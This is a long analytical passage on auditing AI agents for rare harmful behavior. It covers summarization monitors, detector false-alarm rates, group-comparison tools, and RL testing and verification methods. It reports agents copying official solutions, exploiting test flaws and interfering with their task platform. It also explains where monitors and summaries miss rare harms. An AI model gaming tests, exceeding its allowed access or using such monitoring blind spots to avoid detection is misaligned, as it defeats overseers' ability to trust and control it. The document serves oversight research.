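Clio's published accuracy figures also concern common topics. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics to the right topic. With 19,488 conversations on 18 harmful topics, it got 84% right. Both sets averaged about 1,000 conversations per topic, so the tests don't measure how often Clio misses a topic that appears in only one or two conversations. In a manual check of real groups, about 3% of the conversations in each group didn't clearly belong there. If a dangerous behavior made up 1% of a group, a reviewer could easily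 mistake those conversations for grouping errors.

### Summarizing one user at a time

Anthropic built a separate system to monitor Claude's use of computers, where the model clicks and types in place of a person. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes its two levels. The first summarizes each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), in a few hundred tokens. The second combines up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report on what that user is doing.

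SySLLM and Anthropic's system both summarize summaries, but their instructions to the language model differ. In its prompt, Anthropic defines several tiers of harm with examples and instructs the model to analyze potential harms and flag obviously harmful use that the definitions don't cover. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the definitions had not mentioned. It also cites representative interactions, so a reviewer can check its conclusions against the originals.

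Grouping interactions by user makes rare behavior a larger share of the logs being summarized. One harmful interaction among a million is very unlikely to influence a summary of all of them. But if the user responsible had only 200 interactions, it is one of the 200 covered by that user's report, and the language model's task is to find such exceptions.

Sumers and colleagues had staff compare the first-level summaries with the originals. The staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to determine harm and 98% complete enough. The sample included deliberate attempts at misuse by Anthropic's own testers, so the figures are more relevant to an audit than figures from a random sample would be. But an overall completeness score has the same weakness as fidelity, because omitting every detail of a very rare harm would barely lower it.

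The second level is harder to check, as Sumers and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewers started with the user report. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This catches false alarms efficiently, but reviewers have little chance of finding a violation that the report left out. To estimate how often reports miss violations, they would also need to read original interactions from users whose reports looked harmless.

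### Asking every transcript the same question

Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, can search transcripts before grouping them. In one workflow from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a language model reads each transcript separately and answers a question about it, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A later step groups the positive answers by cause. A model asked whether the robot ever drives towards a person could detect either version of the warehouse robot from one encounter, however many harmless transcripts there are, because it never has to summarize them together.

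The drawback is that someone has to think of the question, as in Boggess and colleagues' work on robot teams. Docent also supports open-ended searches, but these can again favor common behavior over rare behavior. For finding common failures, Transluce's *Docent Agent* recommends dividing groups further until an insight is "actionable and prevalent" enough. This is sensible for a developer deciding what to fix first, but an auditor would want to look for harm instead of prevalence.

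The system in *Insights Generator* (2026) first proposes hypotheses about the agent, then tests each one against every transcript, comparing successful and failed runs. The test would count a rare behavior accurately, but only if the first stage had produced a hypothesis about it.

Reading every transcript also costs more for agents than for conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a Clio run on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each costs $48.81. Agent transcripts can be hundreds of times longer. If each question needs a separate reading, 100,000 transcripts of 200,000 tokens each would cost about $5,000 per question at Clio's price for reading text.

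*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) is designed to reduce how much text a language model must read. It divides transcripts into steps, which can number in the millions, and groups the steps by their embeddings. A language model then names each group after reading only a small sample from it. Taxi also keeps the full text of every step and lets users search it without a language model. A search for an error message finds it even if it occurs only once, but would miss the same event described in different words.

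Taxi's groups can also become out of date. In the simplest version, each new step joins the closest existing group, so a new kind of behavior gets an existing group's name. Other versions define groups by text patterns or written descriptions and leave a step unassigned if it fits none of them. Those unassigned steps are a good place for an auditor to start reading.

### When most alerts are false

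A yes-or-no question avoids the problem of merging, but rarity then causes a different one. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to show how the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the behavior is:

Precision = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π))

If a reader flags 90% of the transcripts that contain a harmful behavior and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the share of its alerts that are correct depends on how common the behavior is. If half the transcripts contain it, 99% of the alerts are correct. If 5% do, 83% are correct. If 1 in 10,000 does, fewer than 1% are correct, and the auditor reads about 111 false alerts for each correct one.

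Real detectors can do much worse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests programs that look for agents under an attacker's influence. One has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scores a random attacked run above a random unattacked run 87.9% of the time. With 2% of runs attacked and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, which is 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 1 in 10,000 runs were attacked, the same error rates would produce about 2,500 false alerts for every true one.

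The false alert rate also depends on the kind of harmless run. This detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of deliberately difficult ones. An auditor who tested it only on ordinary runs would underestimate how often it raises false alerts.

A list of alerts can be too long to read even when the behavior they are meant to catch is very rare. Auditors would have less to read if they grouped the alerts and checked at least one from every group, including the smallest. Links to the source also speed up checking. *Transect* (2026) turns long evaluation transcripts into accounts that link each activity to the original text, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a simple scanner that returns the exact message where a command failed.

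### Comparing groups of agents

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, look for misbehavior without asking a specific question. They compare groups of runs, such as different models on the same test, and look for actions that are much more common in one group. A language model summarizes each action in general terms, and the system places the summaries on a two-dimensional map so that similar actions are close together. For a group g and a point p on the map, it then calculates

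Δ(p) = density of group g at p − average density of the other groups at p

A large positive value means this group does something unusually often. When suggesting which actions to read first, the system favors points that have high values and are far from those it has already suggested, so that it doesn't show the same behavior repeatedly.

In one of the three tests, a coding model sometimes looked through a project's history, where it could find the official solution. It did this in only 79 of its 4,006 actions (2.0%), but those actions formed a visible cluster. In another test, the researchers found a previously unknown flaw that let models copy answers. After the test's maintainers fixed it, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

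Zhong and colleagues also counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching the first confirmed case:

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summarizing actions | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

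The full method needed 6 to 23 times fewer readings than random order. Comparing groups made a large difference only for ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that agents can't pass honestly, and the result without the comparison varied widely between runs.

For SWE-bench, reviewers would have had to read about ten times as many actions without summaries. The original text of an action contains names from a particular project, which scatter instances of the same behavior across the map. Summarizing removes those names, so the instances appear close together. In this case, the coarser description made the uncommon behavior easier to find because the details it removed had nothing to do with the misbehavior.

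The same step could remove the wrong detail from the warehouse log. If "drives forward with a person ahead" is summarized as "drives forward", version B's behavior would look like ordinary driving. These tests also involved behavior that was uncommon but not extremely rare. Even in the hardest test, a reviewer checking actions in random order would reach a case after about 91 actions, which suggests a rate of around 1%. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, version A's acceleration would add only 0.01% to the robot's total density, so it would barely show on the map.

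Comparing groups also hides any behavior they share. Five models lost points when the maintainers fixed the flaw in Commit0, four of them by about 12 points each. The fifth, which had used the flaw most, stood out on Hodoscope's map. If all five had used it equally, the map would have shown no difference in density.

The method still found a problem that direct judgment missed. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading the project history, the model classified the action as routine. It recognized the problem only after reading a report that described it.

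### One rate for many environments

Comparisons between tasks can be as informative as comparisons between models. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organization, with one agent directing up to eight others, in 147 environments. Every one to three days, they audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. In 25 environments, they saw agents interfere with the platform that ran the tasks instead of working on the task. One of these environments posed computer security challenges, and agents interfered with the platform in 23 of its 146 sessions. These attempts ended the agents' own sessions, and the researchers found no case where an agent obtained credentials.

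That environment had 23 cases in 146 sessions, a rate of 16%. If each of the other 24 environments had one case, the total would be 47. The pooled rate would then be 0.47% in a round of 10,000 sessions and 0.047% in a round of 100,000. If every environment had the 0.47% rate, 146 sessions would contain fewer than one case on average, so chance can't explain 23.

The separate rates are more useful than the pooled rate for deciding where to use the model. They show a serious problem in security tasks and no observed cases in most environments, whereas the pooled rate of 0.47% suggests an occasional problem anywhere. Security tasks reward agents for testing the limits of a system, which may be why some went on to test the platform itself.

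Separate rates also affect which sessions an auditor should read. An auditor who reads 1,470 sessions at random from a round of 100,000 has about a 29% chance of seeing at least one of the 23 cases. Reading the same number of sessions, but taking ten from each of the 147 environments, raises the chance to 83%. Sampling by environment helps here because the security environment supplied only a small part of the round. If it had supplied most of the sessions, random reading would have worked better.

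A report could include this information without 147 rows by giving the pooled rate, the number of environments with at least one case, and the highest rate in any environment, along with that environment's session count. Under the assumption above, these would be 0.47% overall, 25 of 147 environments, and 23 of 146 sessions in the worst environment. The session count matters because one case in an environment with ten sessions gives a rate of 10%, which could easily be luck.

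Pooling can mislead within one environment as well. In a set of coding tasks, Zarov and colleagues removed one route to the official solutions, and agents in 24 of 66 sessions then found another. The sessions with copying averaged 0.58 and the rest averaged 0.05, so the overall average of about 0.24 doesn't represent either group. To catch cases like this, the researchers looked for suspicious clusters of identical scores and examined the three best sessions in each environment. The second check assumes that misbehavior raises scores, so it would not find an agent that caused harm and scored badly.

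The rates of different kinds of misbehavior can also move in opposite directions. *Wink* (2026) reports misbehavior in about 29% of a set of coding-agent transcripts. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, departures from the user's instructions became less common, while endless loops and failed tool calls became more common. A single combined rate could have stayed the same despite these changes.

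The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives each model one cheating rate over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If every scenario has the same number of runs, a rate of 0.8% could mean 0.8% in each scenario, or 20% in one and none in the others. A rate of 4.1% could mean cheating in every run of one scenario and almost none elsewhere. The single rate ranks models fairly by how often they cheat across the whole set, but a company that plans to use a model for one kind of work needs the rate for the scenarios that resemble that work.

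## Using grouped states to find failures

A failure rate describes runs that have already happened. If a dangerous run isn't in the log, the auditor has to search for it or watch for signs of it while the agent works. STARLA, a system built by Zolfagharian and colleagues, searches by generating new episodes that are likely to fail. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that warns of a safety violation before it happens.

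Both systems merge states for use by a program instead of a human reader. The researchers also tried many levels of coarseness and measured how well each one predicted failures, which has been done for few of the methods meant for human readers.

### The width d

Both systems use the buckets of width d described earlier. They divide each Q-value by d, round up, and merge two states if the results match for every action. Suppose two actions have Q-values (7.2, 3.1) in one state and (7.9, 3.9) in another. With d = 1, both states become (8, 4), so they merge. With d = 0.5, they become (15, 7) and (16, 8), so they stay separate.

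The bucket edges are arbitrary. At d = 1, a state with Q-values (8.1, 3.9) becomes (9, 4) and is not grouped with (7.9, 3.9), even though these two states are much closer to each other than the two that merged.

Zolfagharian and colleagues state that the agent takes the same action in every state of a group. This is true if states are grouped only when their Q-values are exactly equal, but grouping them by buckets doesn't guarantee it. In the earlier warehouse example, the robot drives forward in an empty aisle and accelerates when a person is there, but both states become (10, 10) at d = 1, so they share a group.

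### Predicting failure from the groups an episode visits

Each episode becomes a row with one entry per abstract state, which is 1 if the agent entered that state at least once and 0 if it didn't. With five abstract states, an episode that passes through the first, second and fourth becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The row doesn't record the order of the visits. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that predicts by majority vote, then learns which rows tend to come from failed episodes.

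If d is very small, nearly every state gets its own group, and few groups appear in more than one episode. One episode is too little data for the classifier to learn whether a group is a sign of danger. If d is very large, all episodes pass through the same few groups, so safe and unsafe episodes produce the same rows.

Zolfagharian and colleagues measured this on two standard tasks. In Cart-Pole, an episode counted as a failure if the cart left its track, but not if the pole fell. In Mountain Car, it counted as a failure if the car went over the left edge. They trained the classifier on 70% of about 2,100 to 2,300 episodes per task and tested it on the rest.

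| Task | Width d | Abstract states | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% |
| Cart-Pole | 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% |
| Cart-Pole | 1 (chosen) | 1,035 | 97% |
| Cart-Pole | 10 | 48 | 79% |
| Cart-Pole | 100 | 4 | 77% |
| Mountain Car | 0.005 | 256,826 | 79% |
| Mountain Car | 0.1 | 160,142 | 88% |
| Mountain Car | 0.5 | 83,887 | 99% |
| Mountain Car | 500 (chosen) | 93 | 99% |
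| Mountain Car | 10,000 | 9 | 93% |

At the finest setting, the classifier learned almost nothing. Labeling every episode safe would have been about as accurate, because about 65% of the Cart-Pole episodes and 80% of the Mountain Car episodes were safe. In Cart-Pole, the classifier did better even with four groups of states than with 195,073.

The researchers chose the width that gave the highest accuracy while greatly reducing the number of groups. For Mountain Car, accuracy was 99% at every width they tried from 0.5 to 1,000, so they chose based on the number of groups.

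They attribute the difference between the two chosen widths to the complexity of the environments, but the Mountain Car figures suggest another cause. The task has three actions. If each action's Q-values fell into only two buckets, there could be at most eight groups, so nine groups at d = 10,000 mean that some action's Q-values differ by more than 10,000. The agent loses only 1 point per step for at most 200 steps, and its average reward was −125, so some of its learned Q-values must be wildly wrong. The groups may partly be separating states with very inaccurate estimates from the rest. That could help to predict this agent's failures, but it might not work for an agent with better estimates.

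Choosing d by accuracy also works only if failures are common. If 1 episode in 10,000 failed, a classifier that labeled every episode safe would be 99.99% accurate at every width. A set of 2,111 episodes would have only a 19% chance of including any failures for the classifier to learn from.

### How STARLA searches

STARLA uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of episodes and repeatedly combines and alters the most promising ones. It starts with 1,500 random runs of the agent and then repeats these steps for up to ten generations:

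1. Score each episode on its total reward, its predicted probability of failure, and how strongly the agent preferred its chosen actions to the next most likely ones. The search favors low reward, a high probability of failure and weak preferences.
2. Join the start of one episode to the end of another at a point where both pass through the same abstract state.
3. Occasionally change one state slightly, such as by tilting the pole, and run the agent from there.
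4. Carry the best episodes forward, and store any that reach a target on at least one score.

The second step builds new episodes without running the simulator, by joining episodes that share a group. It uses the same groups as the classifier. If the groups are too fine, two episodes rarely share one, so the algorithm often has nowhere to join them. Groups that are too coarse may lead it to connect situations that the agent could never move between.

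STARLA therefore runs the stored episodes at the end to check that they fail. If the agent picks a different action from the one in the stored episode, STARLA shows it the stored state instead of the real one and lets it choose again. The researchers argue that real sensors are imperfect too, and that the two states were usually similar, with a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94% of these cases in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car. But cosine distance doesn't measure differences in size, so it would be zero even if the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation all doubled. Some of the failures may therefore depend on showing the agent a state noticeably different from the one it was in.

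Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing twice, giving both methods the same number of episodes. They left the 1,500 starting runs out of the count in one comparison, as if the auditor already had them, and included them in the other.

| Task | Starting runs counted | Episodes | Failures, random testing | Failures, STARLA | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | No | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 | 32% |
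| Cart-Pole | Yes | 6,941 | 2,291 | 2,861 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | No | 2,948 | 390 | 466 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | Yes | 4,448 | 591 | 657 | 11% |

The differences are statistically significant, but random testing already found a failure in 33% of Cart-Pole episodes and 13% of Mountain Car episodes. The researchers acknowledge that failures were common because the standard rewards do little to prevent them, and they expect far fewer in real systems. If 1 episode in 10,000 failed, finding 32% more failures would reduce the number of episodes needed per failure from 10,000 to about 7,600. The actual gain could be smaller, since there would be an 86% chance that the 1,500 starting runs contained no failures.

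STARLA's results can also help an auditor understand why an agent fails. The researchers trained decision trees on the failures and got rules such as "the episode enters groups 12 and 23 but never group 5". They looked up the original states in each group. In groups 12 and 23, the cart is near the right edge with the pole leaning sharply to the right, so the agent can keep the pole up only by driving off the track. In group 5, the pole leans less and the cart has more room.

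In Cart-Pole, these rules had a median precision of 98.75%, but half the episodes in that test were failures. If only 1 in 10,000 episodes were a failure and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the episodes that matched a rule would be failures.

### SMARLA's early warnings

SMARLA gives its classifier the groups that the agent has entered so far, and updates the prediction at every step. It averages the failure probabilities from the classifier's trees and calculates a 95% confidence interval around the average. It issues a warning when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%. Using the lower end would generally produce later warnings but fewer false alarms.

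This interval measures how much the trees disagree, divided by the square root of the number of trees. Adding trees narrows it even if there is no new evidence, so it shouldn't be read as a range for the true risk.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on new Cart-Pole and Mountain Car agents, and on a car that had to avoid collisions on a highway for 30 steps. Each test had 1,000 episodes.

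| | Cart-Pole | Mountain Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes in training data | 215 of 2,200 | 279 of 2,200 | 222 of 4,000 |
| Chosen width d | 0.11 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Abstract states | 1,659 | 13,171 | 136 |
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| False alarms | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Average step of the warning | 41 | 21 | 4 |
| Average steps left before the violation | 104.5 | 74.2 | 3.1 |

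SMARLA's results on the two simpler tasks were excellent, but on the highway task it missed about a third of the collisions and gave more false alarms than correct warnings. Some of its warnings came only one step before the crash.

The researchers chose the width d in two stages. They first looked for widths with a high F1 score on complete episodes, averaging the scores for safe and unsafe episodes so that the larger class didn't dominate. This average is a better criterion than accuracy when failures are uncommon. Among those widths, they picked the one that made accurate predictions earliest in a run.

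The second stage made a big difference in Mountain Car, where widths from 0.5 to 1,000 did about equally well on complete episodes but took different numbers of steps to reach their best accuracy. STARLA used 93 groups for this task and SMARLA used 13,171. The agents were different, so the comparison is loose, but it makes sense that a monitor needs finer distinctions to judge an episode from its first twenty steps than from all of it.

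For the highway task, the researchers also tried counting how often the agent visited each group. The F1 score reached 92% by step 20, compared with about 85% when they recorded only whether the agent had visited each group, but false alarms rose from 46 to 67.

Visit counts also gave high accuracy with very coarse groups, but with these groups the predicted risk started above the warning threshold in every episode and fell as safe episodes continued. With only a few groups, the counts probably show mostly how long the episode has lasted. Only episodes with a collision end before step 30, so a classifier trained on complete episodes can learn to treat short episodes as unsafe. It would then predict high risk at the start of every episode, when only a few steps have been counted. The researchers excluded these widths, but they might have chosen one if they had looked only at accuracy on complete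 episodes.

### What the grouping does to a rare danger

If 1 in 10,000 episodes were unsafe, an auditor would need about 2.15 million episodes to collect 215 unsafe ones. The monitor, if it had the same error rates as on the highway, would then give about 700 false alarms for every correct warning.

For version A of the warehouse robot, a width of 0.1 keeps the dangerous state separate but may split the other states so finely that the classifier has too few repeated examples to learn from. In Cart-Pole, reducing d from 1 to 0.1 lowered accuracy from 97% to 92%.

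For version B, if the robot's Q-values are the same with and without a person, no width separates the two situations. Cart-Pole's reward has no penalty for leaving the track either, but leaving ends the episode and the agent loses the points it could still have earned, so its Q-values can fall near the edge. If the robot hits someone and carries on with its delivery, its Q-values may not fall in a similar way. STARLA would still detect a collision in any episode it ran, because it checks the safety requirement directly, but the classifier would not guide it towards one.

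A rare danger may also belong to a group that never appeared in the training data. When Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the agents again, they saw an average of 8 new groups in Mountain Car, compared with 93 known ones, and 209 new groups in Cart-Pole, compared with 1,035. The classifier has no entries for new groups, so they don't affect its predictions. For SMARLA, the researchers considered stopping the agent whenever it entered a new group, but decided against it because such groups were few and predictions remained accurate without them. This is reasonable when failures are common and follow familiar patterns. But a new group might be an auditor's only clue to a rare danger, so it would be worth keeping a list of new groups.

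### Learning from weaker agents

A good agent produces few failures to learn from, but earlier versions of it usually fail more often. STARLA therefore adds several hundred episodes from the agent's training to its classifier's data. Uesato and colleagues (2018) base their whole method on this idea in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They train a model on weaker agents to predict which situations lead to failure, then test the strong agent in the situations with the highest predicted risk.

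They tried this on simulated driving and a simulated humanoid, and needed far fewer episodes than random testing to find failures. They also report that random testing can miss failures entirely, sometimes even with as much computing power as the agent's training used. Random testing found hundreds of failures in the STARLA experiments, so those experiments couldn't test the case where it finds none.

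Searching where failures are likely gives a misleading failure rate unless the auditor corrects for it. Suppose a situation occurs naturally in 1 episode in 10,000, but the search chooses it for half its tests. That is 5,000 times its natural frequency, so each failure found there should count as 1/5,000 of a failure. With this kind of weighting, Uesato and colleagues could also estimate how often an agent fails. Estimating the rate is harder than finding a failure, because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop after finding one.

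The method works only if weaker agents fail in ways related to the strong agent's failures. If the warehouse robot hit both shelves and people early in training, the model could learn that a person in the aisle means danger, and help the auditor find version B's behavior. But if version A began accelerating at people only late in training, the earlier versions might show no sign of it. The search would then concentrate on other situations, and the estimated failure rate could be far too low.

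An auditor can limit this risk by choosing half the tests at random. Even if the predictions were useless, finding a failure would then take at most about twice as many tests as random testing alone.

### How guided search does on rarer failures

Several studies from 2026 compare newer search methods with random testing. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) measures the average number of tests each method needed to find its first failure. Its agents failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests.

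| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, random testing beat all four existing guided methods. Three of them, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and QD, rely largely on low rewards to guide the search. In Cart Pole, every successful episode earns exactly 500 points, so the reward doesn't show which successes were close to failure. The fourth, STARLA, uses two other scores as well as reward.

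In Mountain Car, low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests. But it also needs 2,000 successful runs for preparation, which brings the total close to random testing's 2,177.

Lin and colleagues' own method, Prior Random Testing, spreads tests widely but favors the situations that a person expects to be hardest, such as a cart that starts at high speed. For the warehouse robot, these situations would probably include people in aisles. If nobody thinks of a danger, the widely spread tests can still find it, but less efficiently.

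Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave each method 12 hours instead of a fixed number of tests. On a two-legged walking task where the agent failed in 1.6% of random tests, a method called QDFuzz found a new crash in 5.6% of its tests, compared with 1.8% for random testing. But random testing ran more than three times as many tests in the same time and found more crashes, 8,026 to 7,330. This matters for STARLA because it was compared with random testing over the same number of episodes, not the same amount of time. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing might do better when simulations are fast.

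Guided search was more useful in a slow driving simulator, where random testing ran only 2,377 tests in 12 hours. MDPFuzz found 291 crashes and random testing found 157. But when Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes by how the car behaved, the crashes from MDPFuzz fell into 2 groups and those from random testing into about 6. Different methods also found crashes from almost entirely different starting situations. An auditor should therefore count the kinds of failure a search finds as well as the total, which the STARLA comparison doesn't do.

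Neither Lin and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues tested STARLA, so their results don't settle whether its groups would help to find rare failures.

A model that guides a search doesn't have to be accurate in every detail. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model to predict how episodes will unfold, ranks starting situations by their predicted risk of failure, and runs the riskiest in a real simulator. The predicted episodes drift away from the real ones over time, and the risk scores aren't true probabilities because the training data contains extra failures. These errors matter little if the ranking is good, since a false alarm wastes only one simulation. But if the model ranks a dangerous situation near the bottom, the simulator never runs it. A search that finds no failures therefore can't show that an agent is safe, which would require a proof.

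## Formal verification with grouped states

Formal verification tries to prove that a system never does something, or does it with at most a certain probability. Verifiers for learned policies also merge states, often into very large groups, but they treat each group as being as dangerous as its worst state, so merging can't hide a danger.

### The worst state sets the bound

Suppose a group contains 1,000 states. The agent has a failure probability of 0.0001 in 999 of them and 0.2 in the last. The average is

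(999 × 0.0001 + 0.2) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0003

CAPS graphs show averages like this one. A verifier instead assigns the group an upper bound of 0.2, the highest failure probability of any state in it. An auditor who rejects any failure probability above 0.01 would approve the group if they looked at its average but reject it if they looked at its upper bound.

The table shows what happens if the auditor divides the same 1,000 states into smaller groups of equal size.

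| Number of groups | Highest average in any group | Highest upper bound | Low-risk states in a rejected group (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.2 | 999 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 99 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The average exceeds 0.01 only if the groups contain about 20 states or fewer. The upper bound exceeds it at every group size. With upper bounds, coarser groups therefore cause more false alarms but no misses.

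The upper bound, like the largest prediction error, doesn't shrink when a state is rare. But it rises only for harm, while the prediction error also rises for harmless quirks.

### Over-approximation

The coarse model also has an arrow from one group to another whenever a state in the first can lead to a state in the second. Every real path then has a counterpart in the coarse model, which makes the model an over-approximation. If no path in the model reaches a collision, no real path does either. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) gives this as the reason a proof about the coarse model also holds for the original system.

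The reverse isn't true, because the coarse model can contain paths that the real system never takes, like the route from the dock to the charger in the robot team example. Such a path would make a summary of the team inaccurate, but in a safety proof it can only cause a false alarm. However, a verifier has to include every possible transition, not only those in a log.

Both versions of the warehouse robot fail this kind of check. In each version, a state with a person leads to a collision, so the group containing that state has an arrow to a collision. The check doesn't use rewards or Q-values, so it works even if the robot never learned that collisions are harmful.

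### Splitting only the groups that cause false alarms

An over-approximation with very large groups may raise so many false alarms that it is useless. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, introduced an automatic way to remove them:

1. Start with large groups. Two states share a group if none of the conditions in the program or the safety requirement distinguishes them.
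2. Check the coarse model. If no path violates the requirement, the real system is safe and the procedure stops.
3. If some path does violate it, trace that path in the real system. Take the real starting states in the path's first group, work out which states in the second group they can reach, and continue along the path.
4. If at least one real state reaches the end, the alarm is genuine, and the procedure reports the path and stops.
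5. If the trace dies out, the alarm is false. Split the last group that the trace reached, and return to step 2.

The split in step 5 has to separate the states where the real system gets stuck from the states that create the false path to the next group. In one of the paper's examples, a system has 12 states in four groups of three, and the coarse model has a path from the first group to the fourth. The real system can reach state 9 in the third group, but state 9 leads nowhere. The arrow to the fourth group comes from state 7, which the system can never reach. Putting states 7 and 9 in separate groups removes the false path, and the other three groups stay the same.

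A careful warehouse robot, for example, slows down as soon as a person enters its aisle. The group "person within two meters" includes states where the robot is moving slowly and states where it is moving too fast to stop. The careful robot never gets that close at full speed, but the coarse model still has an arrow from this group to a collision. The procedure would split the group by speed, but it would not need to split the rest of the warehouse by shelf number or battery level.

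The safety requirement therefore determines how coarse the model is, and a different requirement would lead to different groups. The method doesn't limit the number of nodes or penalize adding one. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the smallest adequate split is NP-hard, so they use a faster method that may create more groups than necessary. The procedure always finishes on a finite system if violations take the form of paths or loops, since it can't split a group with only one state.

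Clarke and colleagues tested the method on the design of a Fujitsu multimedia processor. Engineers had already simplified the design by hand, from about 61,500 lines of code to 10,600, but two other verification programs still couldn't handle it. The new method simplified 144 of the roughly 350 variables and refined the model three times. The resulting model left out much of the design but was enough to expose a bug that nobody had discovered before.

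More recently, researchers have applied the method to neural networks that choose actions. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, report that their approach was the only one in their experiments that proved any policies safe. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extend the method from whether a failure is possible to how probable it is.

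### Bounds on the probability of failure

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) calculate upper bounds on how often a neural network will fail. They analyze the network itself, whereas Bastani and colleagues' proofs covered decision trees trained to imitate one.

The method, MOSAIC, groups states into boxes, such as all the states where a pole's angle is between 1 and 2 degrees and its speed is within some range. MOSAIC splits each box until the network chooses the same action everywhere in it, then calculates a new box that is certain to contain every state that could come next. If the new box overlaps the failure states, MOSAIC counts it as a failure. Grouping by action alone would put the states with version B's person in the same group as ordinary driving, but MOSAIC also calculates which states can follow each box, so its analysis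 would still include the collision.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum and on Cartpole, adding a fault that gave each action a 20% chance of happening twice. They calculated bounds on the probability of failure within seven steps. The pendulum model had about 160,000 abstract states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. Refinement lowered many of the bounds and revealed new starting regions where the bound was zero. The Cartpole model had up to 75,000 abstract states. The calculations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for Cartpole.

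In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bacci and Parker extend the approach to agents that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. For each region and action, they calculate the lowest and highest probability the network assigns to that action anywhere in the region. They split the region until the two differ by less than a threshold φ, so a larger φ gives a coarser model.

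The experiments covered three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, following another car without hitting it, and balancing a pendulum. They also varied the shape of the regions and tested a shortcut that reuses an existing region if that region already contains the new one.

| Task and steps | Region shape | φ | Shortcut | Abstract states | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
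| Ball, 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 7,796 | 63% | 30 |
| Ball, 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 6,273 | 0% | 33 |
| Ball, 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 23,337 | 0.6% | 91 |
| Car, 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 62% | 29 |
| Car, 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 8,395 | 17% | 64 |
| Car, 7 | Rectangles | 0.33 | No | 24,184 | 4.0% | 176 |
| Car, 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 |

The analysis with octagons proves that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps, so the 63% bound is entirely a false alarm. Bounds can get this high because the calculation uses the worst case at every step. If an agent spends ten steps in the group of 1,000 states from the earlier example, the calculation may place it in the worst state each time. The bound is then 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, even if the real agent could pass through that state only once.

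For the car, finer models gave tighter bounds but took longer to build. Increasing the number of rectangles from 8,395 to 24,184 lowered the bound from 17% to 4.0% and nearly tripled the running time. The shape of the regions also mattered. For the ball, 6,273 octagons gave the exact answer, while 23,337 rectangles didn't. But more flexible shapes sometimes gave looser bounds. With the shortcut and φ = 0.33, shapes fitted to the network's decisions gave a bound of 47% for the car, compared with 8.4% for rectangles. Bacci and Parker suspect that the fitted shapes covered large areas that eventually overlapped with the unsafe states.

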